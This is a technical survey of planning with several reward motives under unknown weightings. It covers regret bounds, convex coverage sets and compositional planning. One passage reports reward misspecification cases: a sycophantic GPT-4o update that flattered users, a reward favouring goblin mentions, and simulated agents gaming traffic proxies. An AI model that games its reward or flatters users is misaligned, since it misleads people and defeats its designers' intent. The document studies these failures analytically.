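# Planning against a finite set of reward weightings: guarantees under a misspecified reward, and their limits

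## Motives, weightings and misspecified rewards

A planner is a program that chooses among plans by comparing the reward each would bring. People write the reward function, and they often get it wrong or cannot agree on how much each part should count. One response is to score each plan separately on several motives and judge it under many possible weightings of those motives, instead of fixing one weighting in advance. This approach draws on multi-objective planning, robust planning (the search for choices that hold up when the model is uncertain), formal verification, and the theory of what happens when a reward function misses what its designers wanted.

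### How a plan gets its score

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A plan, which most papers call a policy, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because the process may run forever, the model discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. The value of a plan is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

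For several motives the model needs only one change, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out in full: each step now yields a list of numbers, one per motive (they write "objective"). Adding up the lists gives the plan's value vector V, the expected discounted total on each motive. A weighting w is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the plan's score under it is the weighted sum

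w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

Applying the weighting at the end or at every step gives the same score. For example, with γ = 0.5, a plan that earns (4, 0) now and (2, 8) one step later has the value vector (5, 4). Under the weighting (0.75, 0.25), it scores 3.75 + 1 = 4.75. Weighting each step first gives 3 now and 3.5 later, for a total of 3 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.75. The two scores match for any plan because a weighted sum is linear, so it can be taken before or after expectations and discounted sums. Anyone who knows the weighting can therefore replace the vector reward with a single number at each step and solve an ordinary MDP with standard methods.

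### Three plans and two motives

In an example adapted from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company can send its equipment to one of three sites. Plan A yields 10 units of the first mineral and none of the second, plan B yields the reverse, and plan C yields 6 of each, so the value vectors are A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (6, 6). If the first motive has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 6 whatever w is.

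| Weight on the first motive | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | B |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | B and C tie |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | A and C tie |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | A |

A is best when w exceeds 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. Together they form a convex coverage set, which contains a best plan for every linear weighting. If C scored (4, 4) instead, it would not be best under any weighting, since the better of A and B always scores at least 5. An owner might still want the (4, 4) site, say to keep two groups of clients content, but no linear weighting represents that preference.

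Weights also have meaning only relative to the units of the motives. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, compares two traffic-light settings, one with 10 minutes of delay and a safety score of 9, the other with 8 minutes and a score of 7. With weight 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, the slower, safer setting scores 3.3 and the other 2.5. The faster setting scores higher once delay's weight exceeds 0.5. If delay is measured in seconds, that threshold drops to about 0.016. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list this calibration of scales among the unsolved problems of planning with several motives. Calling "all weightings between 0.3 and 0.7" plausible therefore assumes a particular scaling of the motives.

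### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

The true reward function expresses what the designers want, but the planner does not have it and works with a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it does not preserve the true reward's order of preference. By that definition, a proxy that doubles every true reward is not misspecified, because it ranks everything the same way.

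In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's answers were scored during training with a set of reward signals, and both the choice of signals and their relative weights shaped its behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and small user trials had looked good before release, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

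That account describes two different faults. The first is that the primary signal worked but came to carry too little weight. The second is that one motive was itself flawed, because clicks measure whether an answer pleased someone, which is not quite the same as whether it helped. Giving clicks less weight limits the harm but does not measure the help that clicks miss. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which works only if someone can measure it.

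OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a purer case of bad measurement. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. These mentions then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI removed the signal rather than reweighting it, and filtered the training data.

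In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated settings. Four of the proxies had the right motives with the wrong weights, and one of these led to plans that did badly on the true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it over too small an area, and four of them led to bad plans. For example, one traffic proxy used average speed in place of average commuting time. Larger neural networks learned to stop the merging car on its ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down, which raised both the average speed and the average commute. Wrong weights could also cause harm. In an Atari game whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Nine hand-built proxies are too few to establish a general rule, but the results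 fit the idea that faulty motives are the harder problem.

Even a small measurement error can keep an agent from the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy assigns a small reward to an intermediate state on the way to that goal. The agent that maximises average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state forever, because it receives the small reward there at every step. Reaching the goal would give it a large reward once, but it would then have to spend a very long time elsewhere.

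Whether a mistake counts as one fault or the other depends on the planner's list of motives. One of the proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, for a simulated response to COVID, ignored political cost. Trying other weightings would have exposed the mistake if political cost had been on the list with weight zero, but no weighting can expose it if political cost is missing from the list. The same would happen at the mine if site C drained into a river and nobody had counted the damage. Every entry in the table above would stay the same, and C would still look like the cautious choice. Most work on vector rewards does not consider missing motives. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that this literature largely assumes that the true vector reward is given.

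### A weighting revealed in time, or never

Weights can be "unknown" in two senses, and what the planner has to produce depends on which one applies. In the first, the weights are unknown during planning but known by the time a plan must be chosen. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that wants to cut both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost time, and tradable credits give pollution a market price. But the price of credits changes daily, and computing a new plan each day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of plans in advance, look up the price each morning, and run whichever plan is best at that price. Likewise, if the mining company has computed A, B and C in advance, it loses nothing by learning the weights only later.

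In other cases the weights are never known as numbers. For example, a new train line may spoil a view that nobody can price, or a committee may disagree about what matters. Roijers and colleagues propose showing such people the set of plans and letting them pick, since choosing among actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. The computation is the same as in the transport case, but this approach relies on somebody to make the final choice with the real priorities in mind. If nobody can do that, the planner must commit to a single plan without knowing the true weighting, and even a complete set of plans does not determine which one to run.

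The regret of a plan under a weighting is how much worse it scores than the best plan for that weighting. At w = 0.9, the best plan is A, which scores 9, and C scores 6, so C has a regret of 3. The worst-case value of a plan is its lowest score under any allowed weighting. If every weighting is allowed, this is 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. A plan's worst-case value and its largest regret both depend on which weightings are allowed. If the designers can confine w to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case value of A rises to 3 and the largest regret of C falls from 4 to 1. Choosing by regret can lead to a different plan than choosing by worst-case value.

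A cover is a finite set of weightings chosen so that every allowed weighting is close to one of them, either in distance or in the loss from substituting one for the other. For two motives, the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 put every w within 0.1 of a tested value; more motives need larger covers. A certificate is a bound on a plan's value or regret, together with evidence that someone can check without repeating the planning. Plan C has a very short certificate. Its value vector is (6, 6) and the weights sum to one, so the plan scores 6 under every weighting, tested or not.

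### Does anyone need the vector?

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argued that maximising a reward, meaning a single number, could account for all the abilities of intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objected, in large part on safety grounds. Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that earns one point per round pebble and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent system that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They add that people cannot be expected to specify the right reward in one go, and that priorities change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car that has learned separately about time, comfort, safety and fuel can switch plans at once, while a car trained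 on one combined number needs a new reward and new training. Separate scores also let people see, after an accident, which trade-off the system made.

The pebble example is the weakest part of this case. An agent with three badly chosen motives could be as dangerous as an agent with one, and extra motives protect people only if they include what those people care about. Smith and colleagues, who hope that each motive will act as a check on the others, concede that more motives may make behaviour harder to predict. The arguments from changing priorities and from inspection are stronger. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vector reward for these same reasons, to keep ethical trade-offs explicit.

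The reply is that one number per step can replace the vector once somebody fixes the weights. Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and the calculation with the weighting (0.75, 0.25) shows why. A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues went further and suggested that any rule for combining the motives amounts to a single, more complicated objective, but granted that a vector is easier to inspect and that people can change the combining rule as they go.

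If the single objective has to be a reward given at each step, the reply holds only for linear weightings. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a scalar reward can reproduce a ranking of plans by several motives only if that ranking is a linear weighting. Ranking plans by their weakest motive is not a linear weighting, unless one motive is never higher than any other. In the mine example, A and B both have a weakest motive of 0, but tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected (5, 5), with a weakest motive of 5. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss scores the average of A and B, so it can never beat both. When every weighting is allowed, the weakest motive equals the worst-case value, so a planner that ranks plans by worst-case value is not maximising any scalar reward of this kind.

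Whether that counts against scalar rewards or against the cautious planner depends on which rules of rational preference one accepts. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists five axioms that a goal must satisfy for one scalar reward to capture it. One of them, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. The weakest-motive ranking violates independence because A and B tie, but when each is mixed half-and-half with B, the first mixture gives (5, 5), which ranks above the second, plain B. Someone who takes independence as a condition of rationality will want the designers to settle on a weighting, or average over the ones they find plausible, and then maximise. Röpke calls the reduction to fixed weights a frequent misconception, arguing that real preferences are uncertain and vary with context.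 Röpke is disputing that anyone has such weights, not the mathematics of the scalar reply.

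## How the values of a plan's parts add up

### One equation for each motive

For a fixed plan, the value vector obeys a simple recursion. In state s the plan π takes the action π(s), earns the reward vector r(s, π(s)) at once, moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s)), and collects the value of s′ one step later, discounted by γ:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states. This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs, with vectors in place of numbers, and Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, build their planner on it.

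The vector equation consists of one ordinary Bellman equation per motive, and none of them contains another motive's values. For example, a delivery robot earns (1, 0) per step on the road. After each step, it is equally likely to stay on the road or reach the depot, where it earns (2, 6) and stops. With γ = 0.5, its value on the first motive satisfies V₁ = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5V₁ + 0.5 × 2), so V₁ = 2. On the second motive, V₂ = 0 + 0.5 × (0.5V₂ + 0.5 × 6), so V₂ is also 2. The two calculations share only the probabilities and the discount factor. If the designers later add a third motive, they can score the same plan on it without redoing the other two calculations.

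A planner that has to choose a plan can't maximise each motive separately and combine the results, because there may be no plan that achieves all the maxima at once. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must travel five cells on a budget of five time units, one per step. A fast step covers two cells with a 30% risk of breakdown, and a slow step covers one cell with a 5% risk, although a breakdown on the step that reaches the goal does no harm. The safest plan has an 86% chance of arriving and leaves 1.3 time units on average when the trip ends. The plan that saves the most time leaves 2.8 units on average but arrives only 49% of the time. No plan achieves both the 86% chance of arriving and the 2.8 units left.

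### Joining two sub-plans

Most long plans consist of shorter ones run in sequence. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, give the formula for joining them. Each sub-plan comes with a rule for when to stop, and two things describe it: the discounted reward R(s) that it earns on the way from s, and a handover weight H(s, s′) for every state s′ in which it might stop. The handover weight is the probability of stopping in s′ after τ steps, multiplied by γ to the power τ and added up over all durations τ. If V′ is the value vector of the sub-plan that takes over, the joined plan has, on each motive i,

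Vᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s) + Σ H(s, s′) V′ᵢ(s′).

Silver and Ciosek work with a single reward, but the handover weights do not depend on rewards, so the same weights apply to every motive. For example, a first sub-plan might earn (3, 1), meaning 3 on the first motive and 1 on the second, and then stop at X after one step or at Y after two, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the handover weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for X and 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 for Y. If the next sub-plan is worth (2, 6) from X and (8, 0) from Y, the whole plan is worth 3 + 0.9 + 3.24 = 7.14 on the first motive and 1 + 2.7 + 0 = 3.7 on the second.

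Because the formula is linear, scores under a fixed weighting add up in the same way. A planner that stores the reward vectors and handover weights of its sub-plans can therefore score any sequence of them under a new weighting without simulating them again.

### A journey in two legs

Worst-case values do not add up like this. For example, suppose a journey has two legs, and each leg offers options with (comfort, economy) scores of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). There is no discounting, and every option for the first leg ends at the same station. If the designers allow every weighting, the worst-case value of a journey is its total comfort or its total economy, whichever is smaller.

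| Leg one | Leg two: (4, 1) | Leg two: (1, 4) | Leg two: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (8, 2), worst case 2 | (5, 5), worst case 5 | (6, 3), worst case 3 |
| (1, 4) | (5, 5), worst case 5 | (2, 8), worst case 2 | (3, 6), worst case 3 |
| (2, 2) | (6, 3), worst case 3 | (3, 6), worst case 3 | (4, 4), worst case 4 |

The best worst case for the whole plan is 5, from one comfortable leg and one cheap leg. Each of those legs has a worst case of 1, so adding their worst cases gives 2. This sum is a valid lower bound because each leg scores at least its own worst case under any weighting. It is loose because the worst weighting for (4, 1) puts everything on economy, the worst for (1, 4) puts everything on comfort, and no single weighting does both. A planner that picks the option with the best worst case in each leg takes (2, 2) twice and ends at (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5) on both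 comfort and economy.

Replanning can cause a similar loss. Suppose the planner has taken (4, 1), intending to take (1, 4) next, and replans at the station. If it keeps no record of leg one, it compares options whose worst cases are 1, 1 and 2, picks (2, 2), and ends at (6, 3). If it first adds the (4, 1) it already has, it compares (8, 2), (5, 5) and (6, 3), and takes (1, 4) as intended. A planner that maximizes its worst case should therefore store whole vectors for its sub-plans, rather than their worst cases, and include the rewards it has already received whenever it replans. With discounting, it also needs the elapsed time, since later rewards count for less relative to those already received. Under one fixed weighting, it would not need this record, because past rewards add the same amount to every option's score.

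Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note the same requirement for non-linear scores in general: the state has to include the accrued rewards. Including them does not settle every case, because the designers may care about the average over many journeys or about each journey by itself. Suppose a coin toss makes leg one earn either (10, 0) or (0, 10). After (10, 0) the planner can add (3, 0) or (0, 2), and after (0, 10) it can add (0, 3) or (2, 0). Always choosing the 3 gives an average of (6.5, 6.5), and always choosing the 2 gives (6, 6), so designers who judge the average should prefer the 3. But a planner that has just earned (10, 0) and replans for the best worst case compares (13, 0) with (10, 2) and chooses the 2. Every journey then has a worst case of 2 instead of 0, but the average is lower. Specialists call the score of the average "scalarised expected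 returns" and the average of the scores "expected scalarised returns". These are equal for linear weightings. For worst cases the designers must choose between them, and if they choose the score of the average, the planner should keep to its original plan instead of replanning from the current journey's totals.

Mertens and colleagues show that both kinds of score, and a third, can matter in one problem. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three toxic tasks over a 30-day month, and each worker's exposure is a separate motive. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the worker's skill, plus some noise. Harm rises steeply around 25 units in a day, and again around 400 over a longer period. Without the noise, the most skilled worker would get 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is tolerable on any one day but comes to 525 in a month. The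 next most skilled worker could take over for some days, but would get 28 units on each of those days. Scoring each day, each month or the long-run average leads to different schedules, and Mertens and colleagues know of no method that optimises for all three at once. The daily harm is the easiest to handle, because the designers can add a motive whose reward at each step is the penalty for that day's dose, and this motive adds up like any other.

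### Regret and the choice of handover

Regret compares a plan with the best alternative, so the regrets of a plan's parts add up to the plan's regret only when the best parts together make the best plan. This holds in the two-leg journey. Every option for leg one ends at the same station, so the best journey for a given weighting combines the best leg one and the best leg two for that weighting, and the regrets of the two legs sum exactly to the regret of the journey. The sum of the legs' largest regrets is again a valid but loose upper bound on the journey's largest regret. The legs (4, 1) and (1, 4) each have a largest regret of 3, but the journey that combines them also has a largest regret of 3, rather than 6.

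Now let leg one end at either of two stations. The best way to reach station X earns (3, 3), and the best way to reach station Y earns (2, 2). The best onward leg earns (1, 1) from X and (9, 9) from Y. A planner that travels through X and takes the best option for each leg has no regret on either leg, compared with other ways of travelling between the same endpoints. But its whole journey earns (4, 4), while the best journey through Y earns (11, 11), so its regret is 7 under every weighting. This loss comes from the choice of station, so checking the two legs more carefully would not reveal it.

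The planner should have compared options for leg one by adding each one's value to the onward value of the place where it ends, as the joining formula does. Even then, it can only compare plans built from the sub-plans it has. Silver and Ciosek's planner finds the best such plan, which is guaranteed to be the best overall only if the set of sub-plans also includes every individual action. Bounding the regret of the whole plan requires an upper bound on what any plan could achieve for the whole problem, which the regrets of the parts do not provide.

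### Keeping a set of vectors for each state

When the weighting is unknown, the planner cannot keep just one best sub-plan for each state. Barrett and Narayanan instead keep sets of value vectors and run the Bellman recursion on the sets, working backwards from later states to earlier ones. To update a state and action, their algorithm first pools the vectors available at each possible next state and discards those that are not best under any weighting. This leaves the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The algorithm then takes every combination of one vector per next state, multiplies each vector by the probability of reaching its state, and adds them up. It prunes the resulting sums in the same way, multiplies the surviving vectors by γ, and adds the immediate reward vector. It repeats these updates until the sets converge.

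The algorithm is correct because scoring both sides of the set equation with any linear weighting gives the ordinary Bellman update for that weighting. A single run therefore gives the same results as a separate run for each linear weighting.

On the two-leg journey, the algorithm first drops (2, 2) from leg two, because the better of (4, 1) and (1, 4) always scores at least 2.5. Combining the remaining options of both legs gives (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8). The algorithm keeps only (8, 2) and (2, 8), because (5, 5) lies exactly halfway between them and so is not a corner. Under a fixed weighting, dropping (5, 5) never lowers the best score, since it never beats the better of the other two. A cautious planner can still get (5, 5) on average by tossing a coin between them, but each journey is then lopsided. If every journey has to be balanced, the planner must keep all the Pareto-optimal vectors,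 which usually form a larger set. A vector is Pareto-optimal if no other vector is at least as good on every motive and better on at least one.

Barrett and Narayanan tested their method on a small grid where an agent collects two resources and risks attack on two squares. With three motives (the two resources and the attacks), six plans were best for some weighting. In the worst case, though, every plan could be best for some weighting, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states. The computation needed to handle the hulls also grows exponentially with the number of motives, and Barrett and Narayanan expect it to remain manageable for up to about five. To reduce it, they suggest storing a weighting for each kept vector that makes it the best, and the faces of the hull that enclose each discarded vector. These records resemble certificates, and the algorithm can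 check them in the next round instead of computing the hull again.

Verscht and colleagues extend this idea to programs, including those with infinitely many possible states. To join two programs, they compute the set of achievable vectors for the later one and use it as the goal of the earlier one. A free choice between two branches gives the convex hull of both sets, and a random choice gives their probability-weighted sums. Loops are harder because someone has to guess the right set and prove that another pass through the loop leaves it unchanged. For the robot with its fast and slow steps, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 proposed the set, and the proof checker Lean verified it. With five cells to travel, the set has three corners, one each for the plans that commit to one, two or three fast steps. Choosing between the first two plans with a weighted coin can give a 74% chance of arrival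 with 2.1 time units left on average.

### Solving only for the weights that arise

Computing a complete set for every part wastes effort if the rest of the system uses only a few weightings. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, avoid this in a formal verification problem, where the task is to find the highest probability that a system reaches a target state. Their systems consist of parts joined end to end, often with many copies of the same part. Each part has several exits, which play the role of motives, and a sub-plan's vector lists its probability of leaving by each exit. The weight on an exit is the probability of reaching the target from there, so the weights depend on the rest of the system and need not sum to one.

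For example, one sub-plan leaves by two exits with probabilities (0.2, 0.7) and another with (0.6, 0.2). Nobody can say which is better without knowing what comes next. If the target is reachable with probability 0.8 from one exit and 0.3 from the other, the sub-plans score 0.37 and 0.54. In a different place in the system, the weights might be (0.2, 0.7), and the scores would be 0.53 and 0.26. The algorithm finds the weights and the sub-plans together:

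1. Give each final exit of the system its known value and set all other values to zero.
2. For each part, read the weights of its exits from the current values of the places they lead to.
3. Look these weights up in the cache, which combines the results of earlier solves into a lower and an upper bound on the best score.
4. If the two bounds are close enough, use the lower one. If not, solve the part for these weights and add the result to the cache.
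5. Pass the new values back to the exits that lead into each part, and repeat from step 2 until a test shows that the overall error is small enough.

Say the cache holds the two sub-plans above, each the best for the weights under which it scored higher. Another copy of the part now needs a sub-plan for the weights (0.75, 0.3). The stored sub-plans score 0.36 and 0.51 under these weights, so the best score is at least 0.51. The earlier solves showed that no sub-plan scores above 0.54 under (0.8, 0.3) or above 0.53 under (0.2, 0.7). Together, these limits imply that the best score under the new weights is at most 0.52. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the algorithm can skip this solve.

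Watanabe and colleagues compared several versions with two older methods: solving the whole model at once and computing the full sets for all parts first. They required a final error of at most 0.0001 and gave each run 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The times below are in seconds, and "failed" means a run exceeded one of these limits.

| Benchmark (number of states) | Whole model | Full sets first | Cache for identical weights only | Pareto cache | Pareto cache, joint stopping test |
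|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms10 (1.1 million) | 183 | 8 | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| Chains100 (1.1 million) | failed | 7 | 57 | 27 | 4 |
| ChainsLoop500 (4.9 million) | 28 | failed | 13 | 25 | 21 |
| Birooms100 (0.85 million) | 15 | failed | 32 | failed | failed |
| Rooms250 (660 million) | failed | failed | failed | failed | 273 |

The joint stopping test in the last column combines the cached upper bounds of all the parts into one upper bound for the whole system. With this test, Pareto caching solved a model of 660 million states on which every other method failed, and the cache answered nearly all of the 62,499 lookups. On other models, a plain cache that reuses a result only when exactly the same weights recur was faster. Getting an upper bound from a Pareto cache requires solving a linear program, which can take as long as solving a small part from scratch. The benchmarks were synthetic.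 The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop, but if it does, its answer is within the required error. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) studies systems joined in the same way, but checks whether a plan can make an event recur forever with probability one. It leaves numerical versions of that question to future work.

In robotics, *CHiPS*, by Hentges, Budd and colleagues, combines sets of sub-plans with a fixed division into parts. The planner groups the locations a robot might visit into clusters. For each cluster, and each pair of entry and exit points, it computes the sub-plans that are Pareto-optimal in time spent and reward collected. A higher-level planner then treats each sub-plan as a single action whose cost and reward are the entries of its value vector. In a simulated inspection of 15 sites at an offshore wind farm, using four clusters cut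 planning time from 1,939 to 39 seconds. In a simulated underwater survey, the planner handled 40 locations in 11 minutes with five clusters. Solving the whole problem directly exceeded the 30-minute limit when there were more than 15 locations.

The planner reports exact values for its plans because the vectors of the parts add up. The plans can still have regret, for the reason that the two stations illustrate. The robot has to finish its work in a cluster before moving on, and it has to enter and leave at set points, which rules out some good routes. Hentges and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the areas under the trade-off curves. Their planner reached about 99% of the optimum in the underwater survey and 94% at the wind farm. They had no optimum to compare against for the larger problems, so the loss there is unknown.

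### When the weighting itself has to change

In all these methods, the handover weights are the same for every motive, so a planner can use the same weighting before and after a handover. If each motive has its own handover weights Hᵢ, the score of a joined plan is

w · V(s) = Σ wᵢRᵢ(s) + Σ wᵢHᵢ(s, s′)V′ᵢ(s′),

where the last sum runs over both the motives and the stopping states. A planner that arrives in s′ should then give motive i a weight proportional to wᵢHᵢ(s, s′), and no longer wᵢ. Two common situations have this effect.

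People discount different motives at different rates, which can lead a planner to abandon its own plan. Suppose enjoyment has a discount factor of 0.5 per step and savings 0.9, with equal weights, and that two steps from now the planner must choose between 10 units of enjoyment and 6 of savings. Today, the enjoyment is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.25 and the savings 0.5 × 0.81 × 6 = 2.43, so the planner decides to save. Two steps later, the same equal weights give 5 for enjoyment and 3 for savings, so it chooses enjoyment instead. To keep the relative values it planned with, the planner would have to lower the weight on enjoyment to about 0.24 by then, with the two weights still summing to 1.

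*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) derives the general result from a set of axioms: when time preferences differ, the combined reward has to depend on the history and not only on the current state and action. It proposes adding one number per motive to the state so that the planner can keep track of the shifting weights. A planner that tests many weightings has to shift all of them. If it began with weights on enjoyment between 0.3 and 0.7, the matching range two steps later is roughly 0.12 to 0.42. Staying consistent in this way gradually moves the weight to the most patient motive. If the two motives start with equal weights, enjoyment has less than 0.3% of the weight after ten steps, which the designers may not have wanted.

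The other situation arises when a planner serves several people who disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with a fixed weighting cannot carry it out. With roughly equal weights, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and with very unequal weights, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

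Under the general theorem, the robot should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot then observed. If the weights start out equal, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the robot sees a red cake. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and a fixed weighting would have been enough, as the economist John Harsanyi had shown.

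The arrangement amounts to a bet that benefits both people only by their own estimates. Together they get 30 from it whatever the colour, but would get 40 from splitting the cake. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 from the bet on average. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and add that the loser must remain willing to honour the agreement afterwards. Designers who think Alice or Bob is mistaken have a reason to split the cake, even though both would vote for the bet.

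## How many weightings and plans are enough

The operator of the transport system learns the price of pollution credits each morning before picking a plan. The price can take any value in a range, but the operator can prepare only finitely many plans. The regret of a prepared set under a given weighting is the regret of its best-scoring plan under that weighting. The set is good enough if this regret is small for every weighting that could occur.

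### How regret grows with distance

A plan that is best for one weighting cannot be far from best for a similar one. Suppose that on every motive the values of all plans lie within a range of width D. The L1 distance between two weightings w and w′ is the sum of the differences between their entries, ignoring signs. Let V′ be the value vector of a plan that is best for w′, and V* that of a plan that is best for w. If the planner uses the first plan when the weighting is w, its regret is

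w · V* − w · V′ = (w − w′) · (V* − V′) + w′ · (V* − V′).

The last term is never positive, because no plan scores higher than V′ under w′. In the other term, every entry of V* − V′ lies between −D and D. The regret is therefore at most D times the L1 distance between w and w′.

In some problems, the loss equals this bound. If the mining company could choose only between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10), both would be best at equal weights. If it had prepared only A and all the weight then fell on the second motive, it would lose 10. The bound is also 10, because D is 10 and the L1 distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) is 1.

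The bound is usually too cautious. If C = (6, 6) is also available and the company solves the problem at the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every other weight is within 0.1 of one of these. Both weights change, so the L1 distance is up to 0.2, and the bound only guarantees a regret of at most 2. But solving at these five weights finds A, B and C, and the regret is zero at every weight.

Solving only at the corners, the weightings that put all the weight on one motive, can miss a plan that is better at weightings in between. In the mine, solving at the corners gives plans A and B, and the pair has no regret at either corner. But at equal weights A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so the pair has a regret of 1.

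### The price of a regular grid

A regular grid with a step of 0.1 contains every weighting whose entries are multiples of 0.1. There are (n + 9)! / (10! (n − 1)!) such weightings, one for each way to divide ten units of 0.1 among n motives. The table also shows how far a weighting can be from the nearest grid point, and the resulting distance bound if values range from 0 to 10.

| Motives | Weightings in the grid | Largest L1 distance to the grid | Regret the bound allows |
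|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

With ten motives, the grid is very large and the guarantee is still poor. A weighting of 0.55 on one motive and 0.05 on each of the other nine differs from every grid point by at least 0.05 in each entry, for a total of at least 0.5. Matching the guarantee that 66 weightings give for three motives would require a step of 1/38 and a grid of about 1.4 billion weightings.

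In *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lynch and Agapitos argue that weightings fixed in advance work badly because of this growth. Their method divides the weightings into regions and trains a neural network for each region, with the weighting as one of its inputs. It uses earlier rounds of training to predict which weightings will most improve the set of plans, and adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. This is a sensible way to choose weightings, but it does not bound the regret at the weightings the method skips.

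### Solving where the known plans tie

The distance bound depends on the problem only through D. A planner can do much better by using the shape of the best score. Each plan's score is a linear function of the weighting, so with two motives it is a straight line. The best score at each weighting is the height of the highest line there. The best score is therefore piecewise linear and convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. In the mine it falls from 10 to 6 as w goes from 0 to 0.4, stays at 6 until 0.6, and climbs back to 10.

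A plan that is best at two weightings is therefore also best at every weighting between them. If A is best at 0.7 and at 0.9, the planner doesn't need to solve at 0.8, and most of the points on a fine grid are redundant in the same way. Convexity also gives an upper bound on the best score at any weighting between two that the planner has solved.

*Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, describes optimistic linear support, a method that uses both facts to build a convex coverage set, which contains a best plan for every weighting. The method solves the corners first. It then finds the weightings where the leading plans in its set tie, calculates how much a new plan could still add at each, and solves the one where it could add the most. In the mine, the method works as follows.

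| Solve | Weight on the first motive | Best score in the set so far | Ceiling on the best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | A, scoring 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none | B, scoring 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | C, scoring 6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing above 6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing above 6 |

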